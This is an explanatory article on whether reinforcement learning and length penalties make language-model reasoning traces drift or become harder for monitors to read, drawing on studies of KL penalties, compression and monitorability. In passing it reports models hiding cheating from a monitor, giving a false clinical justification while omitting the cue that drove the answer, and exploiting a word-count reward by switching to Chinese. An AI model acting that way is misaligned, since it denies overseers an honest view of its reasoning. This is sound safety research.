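At an error rate of 0.1%, the drift is about 0.37 nats, and at one in a million it is about 1.06. Each further tenfold cut in errors adds only 0.23. The drift goes to infinity as the error rate approaches zero, but the model can be almost perfect while the drift is still small, without writing any sentence that a person wouldn't. Sullivan and Koller say they haven't established how steep the trade-off is, and that some tasks probably need very little drift for acceptable performance.

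They also raise the objection that all of the drift their theorem requires could come from the answers, with no change in how often the model writes each trace. They reply that this would still be language drift, and give the example of a task that people usually fail. Human traces for such a task mostly lead to wrong answers. If a model kept writing those traces but followed them with right answers, it would have to be interpreting them differently from the people who wrote them.

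That is a good description of semantic drift, but a model can also improve by writing correct traces more often. Suppose one human attempt in a thousand succeeds, and a model learns to write solutions like that one, in the same words, 99% of the time. Its drift is about 4.6 nats, even though no word has changed meaning. Hard problems don't seem to require a new language either. Sullivan and Koller cite an article in which nine mathematicians discuss the AI-generated disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. The disproof shows that people can follow an argument no person had found, although it is a finished proof and not a reasoning trace.

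### What a KL penalty preserves

The theorems leave out the penalty that some developers use to keep a model near its starting point. With that penalty, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_0)$$

where *y* is a complete response, including its trace, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy then has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

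*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short proof, which sets the derivative of the objective to zero under the constraint that probabilities sum to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

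Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\, e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}$$

If both responses earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and their relative probabilities don't change. Suppose a base model solves a problem in plain English 30% of the time, solves it in an odd private style 0.3% of the time, and otherwise fails. At the optimum with a small β, nearly all the failures disappear. Plain solutions rise to about 99% of responses and odd ones to about 1%, which is the same 100 to 1 ratio as before. This is the best mathematical support for the pretraining view, because it shows how training can greatly improve a model's accuracy without changing the language it uses.

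A fixed reference model also makes the drift in the theorem on outcome rewards finite. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimum can drift at most 1/β nats further from human language than the reference model already had. This limit is 10 nats when β = 0.1. DeepSeek used β = 0.001 for R1-Zero, which raises the limit to 1,000 nats and hardly constrains drift.

The protection depends on the rewards being exactly equal. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. If another reward term gave odd traces a bonus of 0.01, then at β = 0.001 the odds would shift toward them by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Odd traces would go from 100 times less likely than plain English to about 220 times more likely.

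A difference in success rates is harder to analyse. Suppose the odd style succeeds 60% of the time and the plain style 50%. If the network can learn to produce only the successful traces in each style, the odd style's frequency relative to the plain style grows by a factor of only 1.2, the ratio of the success rates. If the network can't predict which traces will succeed, it can improve only by changing how often it uses each style. The relevant gap is then 0.1 in average reward, and at β = 0.001 the odd style would almost completely replace the plain one. Real training falls between these extremes, so even an exact formula for the optimum doesn't determine what happens when one style works better.

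### Training without the penalty

Without the KL term, the objective gives every always-correct policy the same score, so the result depends on the path training takes from the base model.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this route tends to end near its starting point. Their "razor" is the principle that, among the ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning prefers those closest to the original model in KL divergence. With a reward of 1 or 0, the closest policy that is always correct is simple to construct. It discards the base model's wrong responses and scales up the rest:

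$$q(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_0(S)} \quad \text{for } y \in S$$

Here *S* is the set of correct responses and π₀(*S*) is the base model's success rate. Correct responses keep their original proportions relative to one another, as they do with a KL penalty. The divergence of *q* from the base model is −ln π₀(*S*), so it is 0.69 nats if the base model succeeds half the time and 4.6 nats if it succeeds 1% of the time.

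Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a standard form of reinforcement learning converges to the closest correct policy. They treat each update as selecting the correct samples from the model's own output and then fitting the model to them. The proof requires the set of possible policies to have a geometry that neural networks generally lack, so Shenfeld and colleagues say that real training may miss the exact solution.

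They tested the idea without a KL penalty, mainly by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and software tool use. At similar accuracy on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning lost less of their earlier ability than models trained by supervised fine-tuning. A comparison of four training methods on the chemistry task suggested why. The two methods that used the model's own samples stayed close to the base model, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers, while the two that used outside text moved further away.

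KL divergence on the new task also predicted how much a model forgot, accounting for 96% of the variation in a toy experiment with handwritten digits and 71% in the language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models internally represented random Wikipedia paragraphs, similarity to the base model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after fine-tuning. This is encouraging for readability, because words have less room to take on new meanings in a network that still represents ordinary English in much the same way. But they did not study the readability of traces, and they say the link between divergence and forgetting is untested at the scale of the leading models.

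Other comparisons also suggest limited change. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning by training the same model on the same mathematics problems with each method. Reinforcement learning brought small gains in mathematics and a slight loss on tests of general knowledge, while fine-tuning brought larger gains and a larger loss. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, reports that reinforcement learning substantially altered the model's next-token probabilities at only a small fraction of positions. However, a small change at certain positions can still alter the rest of a trace.

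These results seem to contradict the theorem that gives supervised fine-tuning the lower ceiling. The discrepancy is partly due to the training data, since fine-tuning moves a model towards the text it imitates. For mathematics, Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1, whereas Sullivan and Koller used worked solutions from a school-mathematics dataset. The two papers also measure divergence in opposite directions. The policy *q* never writes a wrong solution, so its drift is infinite by Sullivan and Koller's definition, even though it is the correct policy closest to the base model by the razor's measure.

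### When the common style pulls ahead

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, reach a different result for training without a KL penalty. They find that equally rewarded outcomes do not keep their proportions, because the more common one pulls ahead. In an idealised model of training by very small steps, two outcomes with probabilities *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ and advantages *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ change according to

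$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

If two outcomes are both correct, they have equal advantages, and the more likely one is reinforced more strongly. Suppose a model starts with 30% plain correct traces, 10% odd correct traces and 60% failures. If we treat these as three outcomes and follow the equation until accuracy reaches 99%, the ratio of plain to odd correct traces grows from 3:1 to about 24:1.

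The two analyses differ because Shenfeld and colleagues assume that each update fits the model fully to its correct samples, whereas Sinha and colleagues model a gradual adjustment. In both, a language that dominates at the start stays dominant as long as it works as well as the alternatives. *Cross-lingual Collapse* finds that traces revert to the main language of pretraining, as one would expect if training makes the common style more common.

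The tendency that provides this protection also makes a model's solutions less varied, and researchers are trying to counteract it. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good responses that are unlikely under the reference model. Sinha and colleagues divide the reward by how often the final outcome occurs, so on a problem with one right answer, plain and odd traces that reach it would earn the same reward. But a method that rewarded traces for being rare could also encourage strange language, if the strange traces were correct.

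All of these calculations concern the probabilities of texts. They protect a word's visible use as well as its frequency: if the base model seldom writes "verified" without showing a check, the optimum won't write it that way more often unless doing so earns more reward. They don't cover what the network computes when it writes the word. The full version of the Price equation in Soubki and colleagues' work has a separate term for this kind of change:

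$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\, \Delta s]$$

The first term covers changes in how common each text is. The second covers a change Δ*s* in the trait of the same text, which can happen when the trait depends on the model's internal state. For example, if the model once wrote "verified" alongside an internal check and later wrote it without one, the second term would include that loss. Soubki and colleagues deliberately held this term at zero in their experiments by measuring either the text itself or a part of the network that training could not alter, so their results don't show how fast hidden meanings change.

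### Why unfamiliar tasks might be different

Sullivan and Koller accept that allowing language to drift does not cause it to drift, and that RL's Razor seems to predict little drift. They attribute drift to the need for new behaviour. If a base model can already solve a task some of the time, training can draw out that ability without changing the wording, a process they call behaviour sharpening. If it can't, training has to find new behaviour. They hypothesise that when nothing constrains the trace, the pressure that produces new ways of reasoning also makes new ways of writing more likely.

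Group-based training could cause this because it gives each success more weight when successes are rare. In a group of 64 responses with 32 successes, each success has an advantage of +1. If only one response succeeds, its advantage is about +7.9, and any strange wording in it is reinforced that much more strongly. A few lucky traces can therefore shape the style of later responses.

This kind of training works only on problems that the current model sometimes solves, though, which limits how new a task can be. Each step has to build on something the model can already write. A long series of such steps could still take the model far from where it began, and the hypothesis is most plausible for training that takes many such steps.

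### Three small models and school arithmetic

Sullivan and Koller tested their ideas by training three base models: Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with about 1 billion parameters each, and Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion. They used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with worked solutions that current models find easy. The base models were weak enough for GSM8K to stand in for a hard, unfamiliar task. They had also received no training after pretraining that might have influenced their traces.

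Sullivan and Koller gave each model outcome-based training with a variant of GRPO and, separately, supervised fine-tuning on the worked solutions. They repeated each combination with five random seeds, for 30 runs in total. The readability gap in the table comes from the test in which three other small models guess a trace's answer from its opening part, and it is the area between the two training methods' curves of guessing success. A negative gap means the traces from outcome-based training were harder for the guessing models to use.

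| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy, first answer | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Base accuracy, last answer | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after outcome-based training | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Readability gap, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Readability gap, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

The base models have two accuracy figures because, after answering, they went on to invent and answer new questions, and the scoring program graded the last answer it found. Qwen often got the real question right first, so about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had much less existing ability for training to elicit. As the novelty hypothesis predicts, their traces became less readable than those of their fine-tuned counterparts, while Qwen's did not.

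Fine-tuned Llama and Gemma solved more problems, and a confused trace with a wrong answer may be hard to follow for reasons unrelated to language. To control for this, Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar scores, and the gaps remained. They also checked that the models were using their traces. Replacing a trace with one of similar length from another problem made the original answer much less likely in all the models trained on outcome rewards.

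The case for novelty as the cause is weaker, because it rests on differences between three models. Qwen was the largest, was by far the most capable, and had different pretraining, and any of these could explain why its traces stayed readable. A better test would train one model on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Gemma also had a smaller readability gap than Llama, even though it had less ability to start with and the task should therefore have been newer to it. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma succeeded too rarely for training to change it much. That is reasonable, but it means greater novelty can lead to either more drift or less.

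The gap is also between two trained models, so it doesn't show how either changed during training. The worked solutions were written to be understood, so fine-tuning on them may have made traces clearer than the base model's. Outcome-based training could then score lower on readability even if it left readability unchanged. Without scores for the base models, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from outcome-based training reducing readability and how much from fine-tuning improving it.

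The errors in Sullivan and Koller's sample traces look more like bad working than private vocabulary. After outcome-based training, Llama solved a shoe problem by writing that "the shoes for John's 3 children are 2 pairs of shoes" for each child, while the fine-tuned version multiplied the number of pairs by the price. In another trace, Llama subtracted 2 from 25 by writing "2 - 25 = 23". Gemma gave a girl with 50 friends a total of 100, then added 20 to reach the correct combined total of 120 for her and a classmate. Such errors don't lower the reward as long as the final number is right. Fine-tuned Gemma made similar mistakes, including "10 - 15 = 5".

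Logical checks might help distinguish bad reasoning from changed language. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* describes a check that uses formal logic to find errors in the steps of a trace, applied to a half-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO on the same dataset. A model whose steps fail such a check is reasoning badly in its written trace. Steps that failed when read as ordinary English but passed under some consistent reinterpretation of the words would be much better evidence of semantic drift.

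### Separate runs, separate habits

Sullivan and Koller also had models read traces from copies trained by the same method with different random seeds. Llama and Gemma models trained on outcome rewards did this worse than fine-tuned ones, with gaps of −0.17 for Llama and −0.09 for Gemma, or −0.15 and −0.14 at similar accuracy. Qwen models trained on outcome rewards did better than fine-tuned ones, with a gap of 0.56, or 0.39 at similar accuracy. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each outcome-based run of Llama and Gemma drifted in its own direction. They warn that a model may therefore be unable to monitor another trained on the same data.

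If that is right, it counts against the idea that training leads models towards one superior language for reasoning. If it did, each model's reasoning should have become easier for models from other runs to read. The result fits a process in which models keep arbitrary habits from a few early successes.

But fine-tuned siblings have an advantage, because they all imitated the same worked solutions and learned the same style. Models trained without a shared target would understand one another's traces less well even if none of them had developed private meanings. The models' skill as readers also matters. Qwen's outcome-trained copies were better at arithmetic than its fine-tuned ones, which may have helped them guess. A more direct test would compare how well a model reads its own traces with how well siblings of equal ability read them. If the writer did much better, its traces would probably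 contain something that only it could use.

### Small models, one dataset

The outcome-trained Llama and Gemma models started from accuracies of 1% to 2% and wrote at most 256 tokens per response. The leading reasoning models are far more capable at the start, write much longer traces and train for much longer on many kinds of task. Habits have more time to accumulate during longer training, but a more capable model also starts with more good English reasoning for training to reinforce. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger at that scale. Sullivan and Koller say the drift they observed is much milder than the illegible passages in some leading models' traces.

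The researchers used only GSM8K because they found no other dataset that had worked solutions and that all three models could learn by both methods. Its problems are short, and their solutions follow a regular pattern of small calculations, which leaves little room for new concepts or notation. The researchers plan to add more datasets and to test the theorem about reward, for which they have no experiment yet. That test would have to limit unreadable language specifically to be informative about readability, because a general cap on KL divergence would also penalise a model for no longer giving wrong answers that people often write.

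## Whether length penalties make reasoning harder to read

Sullivan and Koller rewarded their models only for correct answers. Many developers also reward short responses, which pushes models to shorten their reasoning. A model can do this by writing in ways that are harder to follow, although a length penalty doesn't directly reward unreadable writing. In experiments so far, models trained with length penalties have mostly skipped steps in their reasoning and lost some ordinary grammar. No experiment has found a private language, though few could have detected one that gave familiar words new meanings.

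### Why developers want shorter traces

Long traces take more computing time, which costs more and keeps the user waiting. Extra length doesn't reliably improve accuracy either, a problem Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) call an "overthinking trap" in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*. When they trained a software agent to be brief, its average run on a set of programming tasks fell from 105,000 tokens to 34,200, while its success rate fell only from 72.1% to 70.3%, a loss many companies would accept for such shorter runs.

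Users also want to choose how long a model thinks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models come in three sizes, each with about five or six effort settings, according to *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026). Developers can create such settings by varying the length penalty. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained each of its reasoning modes with a different length penalty and context limit. For the highest-effort mode, DeepSeek also instructed the model in the prompt to write out every intermediate step and rejected hypothesis, which encourages fuller traces.

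### How developers charge for length

In the formulas below, *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *L* is the length of the response in tokens. The simplest penalty is a fixed charge per token:

$$R = c - \lambda L$$

*Beam Model Technical Report* describes a linear length penalty combined with an effort setting that caps the number of tokens. With a linear penalty of λ = 0.00005 per token, for example, a 1,000-token response loses 0.05 in reward. A response that reaches the cap is cut off and receives no reward for correctness. The per-token penalty applies at every length, so shortening even a brief response can increase its reward.

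Kimi k1.5, a Chinese model from January 2025, used a reward that compared each response with others to the same problem. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give its length term as

$$\ell = 0.5 - \frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

where *L*_min and *L*_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. The shortest response scores 0.5 and the longest −0.5, and a weight sets how much this adds to the reward. Wrong answers can lose reward for length but can't gain any for brevity. The comparison moves with the group, so the pressure continues however short the traces become.

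A soft limit leaves shorter responses alone and charges only those that pass a threshold:

$$R = c - p \cdot \text{clip}\left(\frac{L - L_0}{W},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

Here *L*₀ is the threshold, *W* is the number of tokens over which the penalty grows, *p* is the largest penalty, and "clip" keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five training runs on an Nvidia model, two of which used no length penalty. One of the others set *L*₀ to 32,768 tokens, *W* to 16,384 tokens and *p* to 0.25, so the penalty for a response of 40,960 tokens would be 0.125. Long responses were penalized only if they scored no better than their group's average.

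Other developers base the threshold on the model's own responses. Li and colleagues start the penalty at the median length of the correct responses to a problem and raise it to 1 at the longest, but only when every response in the group is correct. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) also sets a separate length budget for each input and penalizes only the excess. Its developers did not reward shortening a response that was already within budget, to limit the incentive to delete necessary evidence.

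A target length penalises deviations in both directions:

$$R = c - \alpha\,|b - L|$$

The prompt includes an instruction to think for *b* tokens, and α sets how large the penalty is for missing that target. This method, called L1, can lengthen traces as well as shorten them.

The bluntest method is to cut responses off at a fixed length before grading them. *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026) compared limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens for a robot-control model that also had a reward for staying within budget. The 4,000-token limit substantially worsened complex reasoning, so the developers chose 16,000. When Li and colleagues cut responses short, training became unstable and many outputs contained meaningless repetition. Their soft penalty did not cause this repetition.

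Developers can also teach a model to reason within a token budget without rewarding brevity. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes truncating 3% of the reasoning traces during supervised fine-tuning while keeping the original answers. This teaches the model to answer after unfinished reasoning, so it is more likely to leave steps out of the written reasoning than to change how the reasoning is worded.

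### How strong the pressure is

In training with a KL penalty, the formula for the best policy shows how much a small bonus can matter. If a shorter trace earns 0.05 more than a longer one, its relative probability at the optimum grows by a factor of

$$e^{0.05/\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The factor is about 1.6 when β is 0.1 and about 148 when β is 0.01. At the 0.001 that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, it would be about 5 × 10²¹, and the longer trace would effectively disappear.

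Some training recipes have no KL penalty. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026), for example, omits it, following the earlier DAPO recipe. Without a KL penalty, the pressure depends on the advantages that GRPO calculates from score differences within each group. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) uses this dependence on score differences to show that adding a length reward and subtracting a length penalty have comparable effects.

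It also means that a small length penalty can have a large effect. Suppose four of eight responses earn an extra 0.05 for brevity. If all eight answers are correct, their rewards differ only by this bonus, so the short responses get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. A bonus of 0.005 would give the same advantages. If half the answers are wrong and the bonus is equally common among right and wrong ones, the gap between short and long responses shrinks from 2 to about 0.1. Length pressure is therefore strongest on problems the model already solves reliably.

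These calculations don't determine what the shorter traces will look like. With a KL penalty, correct traces of equal length keep their relative proportions, so a private code has to save enough extra tokens to overcome its initial rarity. If the code gets 0.05 more reward than the plain version but starts out a million times less likely, then at the optimum it would be about 600,000 times less likely when β is 0.1 and about 6,700 times less likely when β is 0.01. When β is 0.001, it would become far more likely than the plain version, provided that training ever sampled it.

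### Four ways to make a trace shorter

A model can shorten its reasoning by removing repetition and dead ends, dropping grammar, abbreviating words or omitting steps. The differences are visible even in a small problem. Pens cost 3 pounds and notebooks cost 5 pounds, and someone buys four pens and some notebooks for 32 pounds. How many notebooks did they buy? Each of the last three versions below differs in one way from the tidied trace, which has the repetition and dead ends removed.

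| Version | Trace | Readability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 pounds. Try 32 ÷ 5 = 6.4 notebooks. That can't be right, because the 32 pounds includes the pens. The pens cost 12 pounds. The notebooks cost 32 − 12 = 20 pounds. So there are 20 ÷ 5 = 4 notebooks. | Good but wordy | Complete |
| Without repetition or the dead end | Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 pounds. The notebooks cost 32 − 12 = 20 pounds. So there are 20 ÷ 5 = 4 notebooks. | Better | Complete |
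| Without full grammar | Pens 4 × 3 = 12. Notebooks 32 − 12 = 20. 20 ÷ 5 = 4. | Slightly worse | Complete |
| With abbreviations | 4 pns cost 4 × 3 = 12 pds. The nbs cost 32 − 12 = 20 pds. So there are 20 ÷ 5 = 4 nbs. | Worse | Complete |
| Without some steps | The notebooks cost 20 pounds. So there are 4 notebooks. | Good | Reduced |

Removing repetition usually helps the reader. Roytburg and colleagues count conciseness as part of legibility, citing evidence that wordy traces make weak models worse at oversight and strain human readers more. But a dead end can still be useful to a monitor. If the model had abandoned the idea of tampering with a test, rather than of dividing 32 by 5, the shorter trace would have omitted the most important evidence.

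Dropping grammar does little harm in simple arithmetic, but readers may need words such as "unless" and "because" to follow the logic of a harder argument. Abbreviations make a trace harder to read and may not save any tokens, as happened with DeepSeek V3.2's animal names.

Omitted steps are the hardest loss to notice if someone checks only readability, because every remaining sentence can be clear. In the notebook problem, a reader can easily work out where the 20 came from, but in a long proof or plan, the monitor may need the missing steps.

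### Telegraphic writing that reverted

Li and colleagues, at Peking University and Xiaomi, alternated training for accuracy with training for brevity. While the length penalty was on, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters began to write in a style they call "telegraphic", such as "cosine even, sine odd". When they removed the penalty and rewarded only accuracy, the writing largely returned to more human-like language. They saw the same pattern in a second round.

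The traces also regained much of the length they had lost. In the first round, 15 training steps with the penalty cut average length by 21%. After another 145 steps without it, responses were 10% shorter than at the start. The word "but" became rarer while the penalty was applied and more common again after it was removed.

This counts against the erosion view, because outcome rewards alone moved the writing back towards ordinary language. However, the team based the finding about style on reading examples and did not measure readability. The training phases were also short compared with those of a leading model, and the model studied had first learned its reasoning style by supervised fine-tuning.

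Every run collapsed under prolonged compression. The models began giving wrong answers immediately, without any reasoning, though their outputs were not repetitive or nonsensical. Li and colleagues blame a loophole in their reward, which applied no length penalty to problems the model failed. In these runs, too much pressure for brevity eliminated the reasoning rather than turning it into a dense code.

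### A compressed model and its partial recovery

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured how compression affects readability and coverage together. They used Li and colleagues' gated penalty to train GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, for 200 steps on hard science questions. GPT-5.6-Luna graded the model's traces from 0 to 4 for readability and for coverage, using Emmons and colleagues' instructions. Each trace's monitorability score is the geometric mean of its two grades (the square root of their product).

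The last column of the table shows the model after a further stage of training that was meant to restore what compression had removed.

| Test and measure | Original | Compressed | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science), median tokens | 881 | 261 | 384 |
| Accuracy | 50.4% | 44.3% | 46.6% |
| Coverage | 3.67 | 3.24 | 3.45 |
| Monitorability score | 3.79 | 3.48 | 3.66 |
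| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), median tokens | 258 | 89 | 119 |
| Accuracy | 78.6% | 75.5% | 76.7% |
| Coverage | 3.93 | 3.79 | 3.85 |
| Monitorability score | 3.96 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| AIME (mathematics), median tokens | 2,646 | 1,255 | 1,637 |
| Accuracy | 77.9% | 58.8% | 64.2% |
| Coverage | 3.78 | 3.41 | 3.50 |
| Monitorability score | 3.87 | 3.63 | 3.69 |

The scores fell on every test, but not by much considering that the science traces had lost 70% of their length. The 19-point loss of accuracy on AIME is harder to dismiss. A developer would probably not release a model with a loss that large, so this tests fairly severe compression.

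Most of the damage was to coverage. The figures don't give readability directly, but they limit how far it can have fallen. For any set of traces, average readability multiplied by average coverage is at least the square of the average monitorability score. On the science questions, the compressed model's readability must therefore have averaged at least

$$\frac{3.480^2}{3.235} \approx 3.74$$

Because the scale stops at 4, readability fell by at most 0.26, while coverage fell by about 0.43. By the same calculation, readability fell by at most 0.14 on AIME and 0.05 on MMLU-Pro, while coverage fell by 0.37 and 0.13. The judge's scores suggest that compression mainly removed steps from traces that remained easy to read. However, the judge could have missed words whose meanings had drifted, because it had no earlier meanings to compare them with.

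The recovery training used no task rewards or feedback from a monitor. It rewarded a trace for making the output that followed it predictable. Let *p*_own be the probability of an output after its own trace, and *p*_avg its average probability after all the traces sampled for the same prompt. For an output of *m* tokens, the reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{m}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{own}}}{p_{\text{avg}}}$$

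The reward is zero if the output is equally likely after any of the traces, because its own trace then gives the reader no specific information about it. Dividing by *m* keeps long outputs from dominating.

A private code could also earn this reward, because a trace can make the model's answer predictable to the model without making sense to anyone else. Anwar and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changing which outputs follow a given trace, relative to the model at the start of the recovery stage. This discourages new private meanings but would preserve any that the model had already acquired.

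On the science questions, recovery training restored 56.3% of the lost monitorability score and kept 80.2% of the token savings. It restored 42.4% and kept 82.2% on MMLU-Pro, and restored 23.6% and kept 72.5% on AIME. When it started from a model with only 100 steps of compression, it restored 74.6% of the loss on the science questions but kept only 37.5% of the savings. Evidently, some of the missing reasoning could be restored with few extra tokens, but fuller recovery took many more.

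Compression also slightly reduced how often the written reasoning affected the answer. Anwar and colleagues looked for stretches of text that clearly changed the probability of the model's eventual answer. They found at least one in 41.9% of the original science traces, 37.4% of the compressed ones and 41.9% of those after recovery, although the margins of error overlap.

The same method also made cheating easier to catch in a coding model that had learned to hide it from a monitor during a different kind of training. The monitor caught 1.4% of the model's cheats before recovery training and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. The model also cheated much less often after recovery training.

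### Three penalties on three smaller models

How a length penalty affects readability depends on the type of penalty. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition mathematics problems using three types: a hard cut-off, a target length and the reward from Kimi k1.5. They then tested whether the models' reasoning traces still helped predict and monitor their behaviour on other tasks.

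For prediction, other models guessed the trained model's answer to a question similar to one it had already answered, with and without its trace for the original question. If their accuracy is *a*_no without the trace and *a*_cot with it, the score is

$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that the trace provides. For the original Olmo model, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 77.9%, for a score of 38.4%. After training with a target length, the score was only about 21%. It fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training setting.

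Scores fell mainly because the trained models gave less consistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly, which made them harder to predict from any explanation. Changes in the score had a correlation of 0.87 with changes in consistency, but only 0.46 with changes in trace length. The Kimi reward cut Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% but still raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

To test monitoring, the team added a misleading cue to the prompt and checked whether a monitor that read only the trace could tell when the cue had influenced the answer. Even after heavy compression, the models usually still mentioned cues that revealed the user's opinions, and no model's monitorability score fell by more than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

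The result was worse for medical questions that included a cue, such as a false claim that most colleagues favoured a wrong diagnosis. Scores fell by 0.1 or less in most settings, but with a target of 512 tokens they fell by more than 0.2 for all three models. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. How much a trace had shrunk predicted the drop better than its final length did. Olmo's traces at the 512-token target were longer than Qwen3-8B's after training with the cut-off, but Olmo scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

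The compressed medical traces were readable but misleading. In one example, Qwen3-8B originally named the misleading cue as the reason for its answer. After compression, it gave a clinical argument for the same wrong drug and left out the cue. The monitor classified Qwen3-8B as ignoring the cue in 40% of responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as confirming its own argument.

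Lewis-Lim and colleagues also cite earlier work with mixed results. Kaufmann and colleagues found that penalizing traces above a fixed length reduced monitorability in toy tasks. MacDermott and colleagues found no consistent effect from a penalty on word count, but their models learned to exploit the reward by reasoning in Chinese. This probably worked because written Chinese has no spaces between words, so the word counter undercounted them.

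### Private code or ordinary words

During Beam's reinforcement learning, the average information in a reasoning token rose only from about 0.9 bits to 1.0. Beam's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, so a token could in principle carry about 17 bits, which leaves room for the dense private code that some people expect. The rise might reflect denser writing, but the mix of tasks also changed five times during the run. Response lengths stayed broadly stable between those changes, so the length penalty didn't keep making the traces shorter.

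Length penalties could lead a model to shorten whole phrases, even if sceptics are right that abbreviating common words gains nothing because tokenizers already encode them in few tokens. Zhao and colleagues shortened traces by adding new tokens for phrases that models use often, and the traces stayed readable because anyone could look up what each token stood for. A model could shorten its traces in a similar way by using an ordinary word such as "marinade" to mean "check this against the original question". Readers would have nowhere to look up that meaning, and the change would be semantic drift as well as compression.

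Such a word would save little, though. If it replaced a five-token phrase ten times in a trace, it would save 40 tokens, which would add 0.002 to the reward at a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens. Cutting one 400-token dead end would add 0.02. With β at 0.01, those gains would raise a trace's relative probability by factors of about 1.2 and 7.4. A length penalty should therefore remove dead ends and optional steps long before it leads to private vocabulary. The experiments fit that order, but they lasted only a few hundred training steps and may have ended before the larger savings had been used up.

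Dense text also takes work to interpret. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* found that models often wrote longer reasoning traces when prompts were compressed more heavily, which offset part of the saving in tokens. A model might also need extra reasoning to interpret its own shorthand, although it would have learned that shorthand during training.

Developers can also build a non-verbal code deliberately. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a model that reasons in sequences of reserved tokens instead of words, with reinforcement learning selecting which sequences it uses. This shows that developers may give up readable reasoning for efficiency, but it is not evidence that an ordinary length penalty would lead a model to do so.

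## What human inner speech and expert shorthand suggest

Schoen compares drifting traces to private notes on a phone, and 1a3orn replies that people facing hard problems invent notations rather than languages. Both argue from human behavior, some of which psychologists have studied. Their findings make terse private reasoning plausible. The evidence for private meanings is much weaker, and people's language changes in response to a kind of feedback that may or may not resemble a model's training.

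### Speech with no listener

In the classic account, *Thinking and Speech* (1934), the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that inner speech, the silent talk people direct at themselves, has its own grammar. It drops the subject of a sentence and keeps the predicate, which is what is said about the subject. People at a tram stop do the same aloud. When the B tram appears, someone says "It's coming", or just "B", rather than "The B tram we have been waiting for is coming", because everyone there knows what the remark is about. In inner speech the speaker and the listener always share the situation, so on this account the subject is never needed.

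Written language, at the opposite extreme from inner speech, has to spell out more than any other kind because the reader is absent and can't hear the writer's tone or see what the writer sees. A reasoning trace doesn't fit either category well, because it is written text that serves the function Vygotsky attributed to inner speech.

Vygotsky also thought that words change their meaning in private use, picking up associations from their context until they have a sense that only their owner understands. He held that these meanings can't be translated directly into outward speech. The missing subjects correspond to compression in a reasoning trace, and the private meanings correspond to semantic drift. He expected inner speech to have both features, and found it odd that anyone should expect it to be comprehensible when it isn't meant for communication.

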